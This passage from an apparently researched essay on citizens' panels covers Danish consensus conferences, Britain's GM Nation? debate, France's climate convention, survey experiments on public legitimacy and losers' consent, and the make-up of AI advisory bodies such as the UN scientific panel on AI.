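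The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told a parliamentary committee that the closure was a necessary change of priorities and not a criticism of the Board's work (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). A minister would probably say this in any case, but the bill supports his account. The Danish adult education association wrote in its response to the draft bill that it was "very surprised" by the news, though it was not a neutral observer because it nominated one of the Board's governors (Dansk Folkeoplysnings Samråd, 2011). The Board had admirers, but apparently no party was willing to protect its funding of 10 million kroner a year.

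A private foundation took over the Board's work on the day the Board closed. Østergaard insisted that the foundation should compete for projects on ordinary market terms, and said parliament could sign an agreement with the foundation if it wanted to give it a special role. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled by EPTA, the European network of such offices, put the foundation's expected turnover at about 9 million kroner a year, not much less than the old grant. But the money now had to come from clients such as municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. The Board's governors had once chosen six topics from 172 suggestions, but the foundation has to find someone to pay for a topic. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the foundation merged with another Danish participation organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024.

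## Do lay panels change what governments decide?

Denmark's parliament sometimes did what a lay panel had recommended, but that does not prove the panel changed anyone's mind, because governments often adopt advice they already agreed with. To measure a panel's influence, researchers have to estimate what the government would have done without it, which they cannot observe.

The simplest way to measure a panel's influence is to count the recommendations that a government adopts. Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations and ministers adopt 14, an adoption rate of 70 per cent. If ministers had already planned 12 of the 14, the panel added at most two new policies. It may also have stopped ministers from dropping some of the 12, which the count would not show. The count also gives a new label on fridges the same weight as a new tax.

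Researchers can also ask legislators whether they used a panel's report. Legislators may remember uses that do not appear in legislation, such as a question asked in committee, but they may also exaggerate how much they listen to citizens. A third method is to check whether a panel put new ideas on the political agenda, which requires a good record of earlier proposals.

With all three methods, it is hard to know when to stop looking for effects. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, point out that institutions may respond months or years after an exercise ends, by which time other events have also influenced them. Sponsors usually want an answer much sooner. Perhaps for these reasons, evaluations are rare and their evidence is generally poor, according to Rowe (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework*.

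### The Danish record

After the 1987 conference on gene technology, Denmark's parliament decided not to fund the genetic engineering of animals in a research programme. In 1989 another panel considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill microbes and slow spoilage. Parliament then adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices, and the country kept to it. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* reports that both panels had advised against government funding for these technologies and that parliament endorsed their advice.

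These are good examples of a parliament adopting a lay panel's advice, because the advice was specific and parliament acted on it soon afterwards. They are weaker evidence that the panel caused the decision, since a parliament that pays for citizens to examine gene technology may already be uneasy about it and might have refused the funding anyway.

The Danish system gave the panels a reasonable chance of being useful. According to Hamlett's *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could ask the Board of Technology for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, so they would have the citizens' report in time for their debates.

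*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) draws on a postal survey and long interviews with members of parliament, and on a representative poll of whether the public had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that public participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their own assessment. He thought participation was more likely to be effective in a country with a strong and articulate civil society, where associations, unions and campaign groups can take up a panel's report and press politicians about it.

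If Joss is right, other countries cannot get Danish results simply by copying the Danish timetable. Dryzek and Tucker's *Deliberative innovation to different effect* supports this view. It compares consensus conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States, and finds that the potential of such panels varied considerably with the political system. Because the conferences all covered the same subject, the choice of topic can't explain the differences, though the comparison includes only three countries. Studies of a single panel can't show whether results depend on the political system. One example is the political scientist David Guston's study of the first American consensus conference, a 1997 citizens' panel on telecommunications and the future of democracy.

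### Britain tries the Danish method

Britain held its first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in London in November 1994. The Science Museum organised it, and a public research council paid for it. More than 400 people answered advertisements in regional newspapers, and a steering committee chose 16 of them. The Open University's page *Consensus Conferences* mentions a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer.

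The panel wrote seven questions, including how plant biotechnology might affect consumers, what moral problems it raised and whether regulation was likely to work. Its report answered each briefly and made several policy recommendations, none of them particularly innovative. The organisers sent the report to politicians, scientists, companies and journalists. Its influence on policy was negligible, according to the Open University.

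A likely reason is that nobody in government needed the report. The organisers held the conference because they were interested in the method, when no decision on plant biotechnology was pressing. Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994) reported beforehand that the organisers hoped to influence policymakers, but no policymaker had promised to respond. The requirement that panel members agree, which tends to remove bold proposals, may also have contributed. It is a less likely explanation because the Danish panels also had to agree, and two of them told parliament to withhold money from a technology.

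The Open University reports that a second British conference, on radioactive waste, dealt with some of these problems and had much more effect on policy. But the waste already existed and the government had to put it somewhere, so the subject may have mattered as much as the better organisation.

### GM Nation?

By 2003, GM crops were a familiar topic in Britain. Retailers had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, campaigners had attacked trial fields, and the government was still dealing with the damage BSE had done to trust in official science. Ministers would soon decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially.

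In 2001 an advisory commission whose members held a range of views on GM called for a wide public debate before that decision. The government agreed, and pledged to take account of lay people's views as well as those of its expert advisers (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). It set up the debate, which became known as GM Nation?, alongside a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits.

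Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, report that the organisers held nine workshops in November 2002, eight of them with people not already involved in the issue, so that ordinary people's concerns could shape the agenda. The public phase ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Six large meetings attracted about 1,000 people. Hosts such as local councils held about 40 more meetings, and local groups organised an estimated 600 or more. In all, some 20,000 people took part. The organisers had such trouble keeping track of the local events that, at one stage, an anti-GM campaign group had the most up-to-date list.

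Anyone could attend these meetings or fill in the questionnaire, and the organisers received 36,553 completed forms. They knew open participation would attract people with strong opinions, so as a check they recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population into ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members read about GM and kept diaries in between.

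People in the open debate opposed GM crops more firmly than the recruited groups did. More than four in five open-debate participants were against them, according to a news agency story in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* reports that just over half wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups also opposed growing the crops soon, but they mostly wanted to delay and were less certain. Over the two weeks they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks. No comparison group answered the questionnaire twice without joining the discussions, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from deliberating.

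The organisers treated the recruited groups as evidence that the wider public broadly shared the campaigners' values, although the groups' 77 members were far too few to establish this. The organisers played the claim down after two critics, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend, challenged it in a letter to *Nature*.

The evaluators had commissioned a better check, a survey of 1,363 people immediately after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. Part of the gap from the four in five may be due to the wording, since opposing GM food is not quite the same as opposing GM crops. But the survey also repeated the debate's own questions. From the answers to these, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) found in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* that the open responses did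 not fully represent British opinion, which combined outright opposition with a lot of ambivalence.

Rowe and colleagues found that participants generally enjoyed the main events and thought the organisers ran them fairly. But the participants were unrepresentative, there was too little time, and the debate had only a minor influence on policy. The evaluators also criticised the unclear aims. The steering board sent them its final list of objectives only after the first workshop.

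People also complained about the budget. One organiser told an Open University programme that they had fought to double it and extend the timetable. Many people still thought the £500,000 budget was too small, though the government disagreed. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, said in the same programme that the spending was "cheese-paring" because the government did not really want many people to join in.

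### The decision on GM crops

On 9 March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, announced the government's decision in the Commons. She summarised the public debate quite fairly, reporting general unease and little support for growing GM crops soon (Hansard, 2004). She then opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape commercially under the methods used in recent field trials, but agreed in principle to one GM maize, with conditions.

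She based these choices on scientific advice about the trials, which had measured how the weedkillers used with each crop affected farmland wildlife. One condition was that farmers grow the maize as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. The other was that the company monitor weedkiller use on ordinary maize and supply new evidence if it wanted to renew its permit in 2006.

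John Whittingdale, for the opposition, said the debate had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial growing, and asked what the point of the debate had been. He misused the figures, since the debate's questionnaires could not measure the opinion of the public as a whole. Beckett replied that the commission had never intended a referendum, and had wanted to explore the public's concerns and questions. That was true, but people who had given up an evening to attend a meeting could reasonably have expected it to have somewhat more influence on the decision.

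Three weeks later, Bayer CropScience, which owned the maize, abandoned its plans to grow it in Britain. The company said the government's constraints had made the crop economically unviable, according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). No other company had permission to grow GM maize there, and the government expected no GM crops to be grown for the foreseeable future.

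Rowe and colleagues saw no clear input from GM Nation? in the policy that followed, even though participants got the outcome they wanted, which was no early planting. Public hostility may have helped to make the conditions strict or made Bayer less willing to persist, but much of that hostility existed before the debate and would probably have had the same effect without it.

Unlike the 1994 conference, GM Nation? took place when the government had a real decision to make and had promised to respond. But the choice between crops depended on the wildlife trials, so the government could respond to the public's unease without letting it affect that choice. People whose objections had nothing to do with weeds or birds therefore had little influence.

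### France and the promise of "no filter"

The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate began with a much stronger commitment. When President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, he said there would be "no filter" on its proposals. Carnegie Endowment (2020) took this to mean that the proposals would be put to a referendum, voted on in parliament or enacted directly by the government. It contrasts the convention with the UK's climate assembly, which was meant to inform parliament and had about a tenth of the budget.

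France's citizens' climate convention was asked to find ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice", according to CESE, the official advisory council that organised it. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, worked for more than eight months and submitted 149 proposals on 21 June 2020. Macron rejected three and promised to forward the other 146. One of the three was a change to the preamble to the constitution, and Macron said this change would place the rights of nature above human rights, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2021).

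The members had substantial help from legal experts, who worked on the proposals so that they could become law. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), a study based on observing the debates, reports that members also interacted continually with the steering board, and that the emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. This probably made the proposals easier to adopt, but it also makes it harder to know whose proposals they were. If parliament passed a measure that a lawyer had suggested and the 150 citizens had approved, a tally of adopted proposals would include it as entirely the citizens' own.

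A climate and resilience bill followed in 2021, and people soon disagreed about how much of the convention's work it contained. Foulon and Delage, in *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, written for the climate consultancy Carbone 4, called the bill a broken promise. Berghmans (2024), in a presentation for the research institute IDDRI, was more favourable and also credited the convention with prompting wide public discussion. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, looked at the longer term and concluded that the convention had more influence than people generally assume.

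| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foulon and Delage | All 149 proposals, against the bill of 4 May 2021 | 18 unchanged, 105 in part, 26 left out |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | 146 proposals, against the bill before the Senate in June 2021 | 46 included, 17 of them in part |
| Berghmans | Measures that reached the climate and resilience law | 62 |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | The convention's recommendations, over the longer term | 20 per cent implemented, 51 per cent implemented in modified form |

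Some of the differences come from what each source counted. France put some of the transport proposals into its 2021 budget, so a count of the climate bill alone could miss them. But the critics and the defenders are closer than they sound. By Foulon and Delage's own figures, 83 per cent of the proposals survived at least in part, and the equivalent figure from Averchenkova and colleagues is 71 per cent. Their real disagreement is about how much a modified proposal is worth.

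It is hard to say how far the government adopted the convention's proposals. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on any route that a train could cover in less than four hours. The bill set the limit at two and a half hours, which according to Foulon and Delage affected only five routes, all of them unprofitable for Air France. This could be counted as a success for the convention, because France banned some short flights after citizens proposed it, or as a ban kept in name with most of its effect removed. Similarly, the convention proposed banning advertising for the most polluting products, but the bill banned it only for fossil fuels.

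The convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their proposals. A source in the environment ministry told Natura Sciences that the low marks were no surprise, since the government had openly disagreed with the convention on some measures. For example, the members wanted ecocide, or serious damage to the environment, to be a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence.

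Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more likely to act on detailed recommendations than on vague ones. The first pattern suggests that ministers picked what suited them. The second is more encouraging for panels because they can make their recommendations more detailed, though members may have written most about ideas that officials were already willing to discuss.

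The best evidence that the convention had its own influence is that several of its recommendations were not part of the established political debate before it began, so ministers could hardly have been about to adopt them anyway. This is also why Averchenkova and colleagues' study is more informative than a simple count of clauses.

### What makes a government act?

France may be unusual. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies have so far had limited influence on policy, perhaps because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their usual policymaking. A ministry with a budget, a legislative timetable and several consultations under way may have no obvious place for 100 new proposals. CAST also notes that policymakers often choose an assembly's format and focus, which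 affect what it recommends. A minister can therefore raise the adoption rate by asking a question whose likely answers are all acceptable, in which case a high rate would reflect the panel's limited freedom to decide.

Good timing seems almost necessary for a panel to influence a decision. The Danish Board tried to deliver reports before parliament debated a subject, while the British panel of 1994 reported when few decisions were being made. But an imminent decision can also leave too little time. The Open University describes GM Nation? as rushed and too late, and its steering board had only ten weeks after the meetings to analyse the results and report.

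A government's promise to reply has less effect than it might seem. Beckett gave parliament a full statement and answered questions on it, yet the debate made little difference. A reply helps mainly when the government has to address each recommendation and give reasons, because it then can't as easily praise the citizens' hard work without responding to their proposals. Giraudet (2022), whose co-authors included a member of the French convention's governance committee, calls for stronger commitments on how governments follow up an assembly's proposals.

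A panel's link to a decision probably matters most. The Danish panels addressed choices that parliament could make, such as whether to fund a line of research. In France, Macron named the ways a proposal could become law, and the convention's lawyers drafted with those in mind. In Britain in 2004, the public's concerns and the grounds for the decision were in separate reports.

These cases are too few and too different to show that any of these conditions causes influence. A government that consults early enough, promises to respond and connects a panel to a real decision probably already wants to act. That wish might explain both the careful design and the result. Testing this would require a case in which a government made a firm commitment and then received advice it disliked. The French convention is the closest example, and the government softened or dropped much of the advice it disliked.

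A government should not adopt every recommendation a panel makes. Voters did not choose the 150 members of France's climate convention and cannot remove them, and parliament has a right to amend any bill. Macron's promise to pass on the members' proposals unfiltered ignored this, so even an adoption rate of 71 per cent looked like a betrayal. A commissioning body could make a smaller promise that it can keep, which is to publish its answer to each recommendation before the final decision, with reasons for every change. Ministers would then have had to explain to the members why the ban on domestic flights should apply where the train takes less than two and a half hours, instead of four.

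## Does public deliberation restore trust among people who did not take part?

A government that answers a lay panel's recommendations one by one may satisfy the panel's 15 or 150 members. But legitimacy depends on millions of people who did not hear the experts and cannot vote the panel's members out. Many of them do not know that such panels exist.

Ireland is probably the best case for public awareness, because its citizens' assemblies prepared the way for legal abortion and same-sex marriage and the media covered them widely. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a survey in which about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the 2016–2018 assembly and around half could identify basic features such as random selection. Awareness is lower when people are asked about such panels in general. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger,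 2024) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of three countries and found that about 40 per cent in Ireland, 45 per cent in Finland and 50 per cent in the United States had never heard of them.

### What happens to the participants?

People who take part in a panel often trust politics more afterwards. Earlier studies reviewed by Germann and colleagues suggest that this happens because participants feel their views were taken seriously. People who accept an invitation may be unusually open to that experience, so the effect might not occur in those who decline.

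Participants' trust in experts can also fall. After the Danish consensus conference on environmental economics in 2003, the project coordinator told Blok that the citizens had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. The citizens had a better opinion of the experts from other fields. Some of the economists complained that the citizens "would not listen". A ministry that hopes a lay panel will restore confidence in its advisers therefore takes a risk, because the panel may think less of the advisers after examining them closely. That result is still useful if the advisers really were ignoring people's concerns.

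### Experiments on everyone else

Researchers mostly study people who did not take part by using survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different accounts of how a decision was made and compare their reactions. People who like a decision tend to think the process was fair, however it worked, so the harder test is whether people who did not get the decision they wanted still accept it as legitimate. Political scientists call this losers' consent.

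Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish respondents whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each respondent then read an invented account in which the country decided the opposite, so everyone was on the losing side. In some accounts, a citizens' assembly had advised beforehand. Parliament made the final decision in half of the accounts, and voters made it by referendum in the rest.

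On average, involving an assembly raised respondents' rating of the process's fairness by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their willingness to accept the decision by 0.4 points. A referendum raised these ratings by about 1.5 and 1.1 points. The larger effect is not surprising, since everyone can vote in a referendum but very few people can take part in an assembly.

The assembly had its effect mainly on people with little trust in politicians. This is encouraging because they are the people a government most needs to win back, even if few of them would volunteer for a panel. Similarly, Pilet et al. (2023) found that support for citizens' assemblies in 15 Western European countries was strongest among less educated people and those who disliked elites. But that support depended partly on whether respondents expected an assembly to recommend what they wanted.

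American voters seem less trusting. Mar and Gastil (2021) ran survey experiments on panels in three US states and found that respondents were on average unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them. Trust was higher among people who were poor, young or not white.

### Would people rather hear from experts?

*Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice in an experiment with 2,376 respondents and 42 policy issues. Respondents saw a decision as more legitimate when an assembly had advised on it than when there was no outside advice. Experts and written consultations increased perceived legitimacy more than assemblies did, and only opinion polling reduced it.

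On this evidence, a minister whose expert committee still has the public's confidence would gain little by replacing it with a lay panel. The experiment does not cover cases where the experts have lost that confidence, as the agriculture ministry's did in Cumbria. None of these experiments measured trust in a particular advisory committee before and after a lay panel examined its work, which would be the most direct test of whether deliberation can repair a committee's reputation.

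Graham also found that advice increased legitimacy most among people who disliked the decision, but did not make them more willing to accept it. Similarly, the assembly in the Irish experiment improved the losers' view of the process more than their willingness to accept the result. A lay panel may persuade opponents of a GM crop that the government treated them fairly without reducing their opposition to the crop.

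### What if the government ignores the panel?

For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2022), Van Dijk and Lefevere asked 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, to read invented newspaper articles about transport spending. In some articles, a panel of 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, and the Flemish government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel. The table compares the results with those from Ireland, where the assembly's advice was either followed or overturned.

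| Change compared with having no panel | Ireland: fairness (0 to 10) | Ireland: acceptance (0 to 10) | Flanders: fairness (1 to 7) | Flanders: acceptance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Advice ignored or overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) | −0.64 | −0.53 |

Both studies found that following a panel's advice helps, but they differ on the effect of ignoring it. In Flanders, a government that ignored the panel would have done better not to hold one, and ignoring it also slightly reduced trust in the government. In Ireland, people saw the process as slightly fairer with an assembly than without one, even when the assembly's recommendation was overturned.

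The two experiments may have produced different results because of their designs. The final decision went against every Irish respondent, so an assembly whose advice was overturned must have agreed with the respondent, who may have been grateful for the support. The Irish researchers also reminded everyone beforehand that the issue could go to an assembly. Respondents who then read that parliament had decided alone may have felt that it had skipped a step, which would make any assembly look good by comparison. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about panels. Countries also differ in whether people expect a panel, and the Flemish result is probably the better guide where nobody does.

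Partial adoption matters most in practice because it is so common. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 panels, in which about half had some of their recommendations implemented and four in ten had all of them implemented. In a study of 39 Spanish participation projects, eight in ten had partial success. When the Flemish government in the experiment adopted one measure out of two, its ratings were 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than if it had held no panel. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a government that adopts half of a panel's proposals could still lose some public goodwill.

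In the Flemish experiment's articles, the government did not explain why it rejected a measure. Publishing a reasoned answer to each recommendation might reduce the damage, but the experiment did not test this.

### Small and unbalanced panels

A panel can also lose its effect if people learn that its members are unlike the population. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* used the basic income question again with 1,308 Irish respondents. In the study, parliament always decided against the respondent's wishes, and any panel had recommended the same decision. Even so, a panel that closely mirrored the population substantially raised both perceived fairness and acceptance, by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary).

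The effect shrank quickly when the panel was unbalanced. When respondents read that people with the opposite view were over-represented by 5 percentage points, the gain fell by about half, and at 20 points it disappeared. Having too many graduates on the panel also reduced the gain, even among respondents who were graduates.

The experiment did not vary panel size, but a small random panel is more likely than a large one to misrepresent the population's views. Suppose half the population supports a policy and organisers choose a panel purely at random. With 15 members, the standard error in the panel's share of supporters is about 13 percentage points, and the chance of missing the true figure by 20 points or more is about 12 per cent. With 100 members, the standard error is 5 points, and a 20-point miss almost never happens. A quota for people's initial opinions would solve much of the problem,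 but Germann notes that organisers rarely use one.

Most people never hear about imbalances in a panel's membership. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, and the Irish media hardly discussed this. But the losing side in a dispute over a technology has good reason to check who was on the panel.

People also seem to prefer large panels. Goldberg and colleagues showed respondents pairs of imaginary panels that differed in nine ways, including whether they had about 20 members or about 500. Respondents generally wanted large panels and clear majorities, and they wanted panels to advise rather than decide. A consensus conference fits the preferences for agreement and an advisory role, but its 15 members are fewer than respondents generally wanted.

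### AI tools and losers' consent

Hearing from panel members directly might help more than reading about them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an online tool that lets people explore the experiences behind other people's opinions. An AI system interviewed about half of the 181 American participants by voice for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Everyone then voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before learning each result, about half saw a display that placed other participants according to their predicted support for the proposal, with recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Every participant saw results that went against their own votes.

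The display increased trust by 0.71 standard deviations and willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though the second effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). It did not measurably change support for the policies. As in the other experiments, the losers' opinion of the process improved more readily than their opinion of the result.

The AI interview made people feel more heard, but the display raised trust much less among those who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people minded losing more because they had put more into the process. If so, inviting people to contribute at length can make defeat harder to accept. Each group had only 42 to 48 members, so this needs testing with larger groups.

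Trust rose the most among people who saw the display without being interviewed. They are this study's closest equivalent to people who did not take part, although they too had voted. A lay panel could try something similar cheaply by publishing recordings in which members on each side explain how they reached their view.

To make everyone lose in the experiment, the researchers selected which participants to display so that average support matched a result they had already chosen. The display therefore showed real people but an artificial majority. One participant suspected that the percentages were fake, then felt reassured after hearing their own recording. This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but the tool raised trust in an outcome the organisers had fixed, and a government could use it in the same way.

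### Manufacturing acceptance

Critics have long suspected governments of using deliberation to win acceptance for technologies they have already decided to support. *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) gives some British examples. In 2004 two national academies recommended early public dialogue about nanotechnology, before "deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear". Tony Blair, as prime minister, had said he wanted Britain to be at ease with radical knowledge. The academies and Blair treated opposition as a problem to prevent, and said little about what would happen if the public listened carefully and still objected.

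Brian Wynne, who had interviewed the Cumbrian farmers, criticised the academies' report on these grounds. He thought early public involvement should challenge the social assumptions built into research, and that the report had turned it into a way of predicting trouble. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects more broadly that conflict is unavoidable in democratic politics, so a process that aims at consensus will tend to hide it. Horst and Irwin call the result "false consensusness", a play on the Marxist term "false consciousness", though they do not apply the label to every search for agreement.

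Horst and Irwin try to explain why consensus appeals to Danes. They point partly to the influence of N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician who thought that ordinary people, especially farmers, understood the life of the community better than scholars did. He proposed "folk high schools" where people would learn through discussion to think about the common good. On this view, experts are partial because each is committed to a specialism, and laypeople can speak for everyone. A consensus conference puts that belief into practice, so it can matter to Danes as an expression of national identity even if parliament ignores the report. According to Horst and Irwin, parliament often did ignore the reports, and they found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into policy. The early cases of gene technology and food irradiation suggest that the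 conferences had more influence than this.

Their argument is cultural history, and they do not test whether Danes who did not take part trusted the resulting decisions. But it plausibly explains why a small panel might have more authority in Denmark than elsewhere. Someone who already believes that laypeople speak for the common good may accept 15 strangers as representatives, while people in a country without that belief, or immigrants who do not feel included in the Danish "we", may not.

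Dislike of experts could also hurt the organisers of public deliberation. In a New Year speech in 2002, Denmark's new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked the "tyranny of experts". His government's list of bodies to close originally included the Danish Board of Technology, which had spent years helping laypeople question experts. The Board survived for another decade, with less money.

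### Was the 2003 conference rigged?

The environmental economics conference is a good test of the charge that such conferences manufacture acceptance, because the Danish government assumed that the method had a future and the background paper was written on the same assumption. Blok thinks that rejecting the method outright in that setting would arguably have been politically naive.

He does not accuse the Board of bias, and the rest of his evidence does not fit that charge well. The citizens' "yes, but" leaned towards scepticism, and they asked for researchers from other disciplines to help design and check the economists' studies, so the conference would have been a poor way to make environmental economics more respectable.

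The stronger complaint is that the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the citizens' statement afterwards. The project coordinator found this disappointing and unusual. Blok suggests that the parties had already settled their positions because the subject was so political. The citizens had been free to criticise the method, but the government was committed to using it whatever they said.

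### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Defenders of lay panels usually answer the charge of manipulation by proposing safeguards. Someone independent of the commissioning body should oversee the process, and the question should be open enough for the panel to challenge its assumptions. The report should include dissent, and the panel should have a real chance of saying no. These are sensible rules for making a panel deserve trust, but there is little evidence on whether they lead people who did not take part to trust it, and that evidence is not very encouraging.

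Researchers have tested independence only indirectly. Goldberg and colleagues described imaginary panels to respondents, some started by the government and others by a think tank or campaigning organisation. Some panels had only citizens in the discussions, while others included politicians, officials and interest groups. Respondents were generally reluctant to give panels autonomy from existing institutions. But a think tank may have its own agenda, so the study does not show how people would react to a neutral overseer, such as a judge or an auditor, who checked the choice of question and witnesses.

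The case for open framing rests mainly on studies of single events. Blok recommends letting citizens challenge the line between technical and ethical questions, and choosing experts who differ in discipline, employer and values. He particularly wants some who understand both kinds of question, because the Danish panel seemed to find those witnesses the most credible. But a balanced list of witnesses may not reassure outsiders. In one result from Mar and Gastil, people who learned that a panel had heard balanced partisan testimony trusted it less, perhaps because the mention of partisans made the panel sound like ordinary politics. This result is not a good reason to hear only one side, but it suggests that organisers should not expect balanced testimony to earn them much trust.

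A panel that reports a close vote may also persuade fewer people than one that hides its disagreement behind cautious wording. Respondents in all three countries that Goldberg and colleagues studied preferred a panel with a majority of about 71 per cent to one that split 52 to 48. Brennan and Suiter, in *What Determines the Maxi-Public's Perceived Legitimacy of Citizens Assemblies?*, have designed an Irish experiment that varies how far an assembly's members agree and how much authority the assembly has. They expect both to affect how legitimate the public considers it.

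The most directly tested approach is telling people more about how a panel works, and it seems to have little effect. Mar and Gastil found that details of a panel's design did not make American voters see it as more legitimate, and Graham found no noticeable difference when accounts emphasised an assembly's discussions, its representative membership or both. The Irish results on unbalanced panels suggest that specific bad news about a panel has more effect than general praise of it.

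A panel's freedom to reject a policy is the safeguard that bears most directly on manufactured acceptance. Some Irish respondents who wanted a basic income read about an assembly that had rejected it, so a panel that rejects a policy can still make the process look fairer to people who wanted that policy. But none of these experiments measured the separate effect of the freedom to reject, because none compared a panel that had it with one that could only attach conditions. Researchers could do this with two accounts in which the panel makes the same recommendation and only its remit differs. If respondents rated the two panels equally, governments would gain little public trust by giving a panel the wider remit, and the case for doing so would have to rest on fairness to its members and the quality of their advice.

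## Do today's AI advisory panels meet the conditions for legitimacy?

No AI advisory panel has been working long enough for researchers to measure whether the public accepts its advice. But anyone can check a panel's rules and first reports for the problems older committees had when they lost trust, such as undeclared interests and value choices presented as findings. The most ambitious panel, at the United Nations, is better protected from governments than the UN's climate panel, but it has revealed much less about its members' interests and what they disagree on.

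### Who advises on AI?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members review research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, publish a report for governments each year, and can issue shorter briefs in between.

An older project, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it might seem. According to a July 2025 notice about the report, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate the experts who advise him on its content. These experts also promote the findings in their own countries.

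The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) listed tasks such as advising on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and helping the national authorities that police the market. The Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of AI developers and to declare their interests publicly.

Companies have also tried outside councils. Google announced one on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it in early April, after employees protested the inclusion of a conservative think tank's president. A company that appoints a council to advise it can also close that council once it becomes embarrassing.

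In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, created an AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members, alongside presidents and officials. The commission is more a forum for interested parties than an expert advisory body. But the public could easily confuse it with the scientific panel, which presented its first report in Geneva the same week the commission was due to meet there.

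| Body | Who chooses the members | Whom it advises | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | UN member states | Assess evidence, without recommending policy |
| International AI Safety Report's advisory panel | 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD | The report's chair | Advise on the report's content |
| EU AI Act's scientific panel | European Commission | EU and national enforcement authorities | Advise on matters such as which models pose systemic risk |
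| AI for Good Global Commission | ITU and its partners | Governments and industry | Discuss infrastructure, uses and safety |
| Google's 2019 ethics council | Google | Google | Advise the company, until it closed the council |

### A contested appointment

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recruited its members through an open call in autumn 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them based on expertise, discipline, region and sex, and also considered nominations from governments.

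In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of appointees, calling the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but was worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The other 72 UN members recorded no vote.

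The margin is less reassuring than it looks, because much of what the panel studies happens in the United States. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the country has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Two Americans sit on the panel, and the Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus six months earlier, so the American government had not always opposed the panel this openly. But a government that thinks the UN should have no role in the field can hardly accept the panel's right to advise it.

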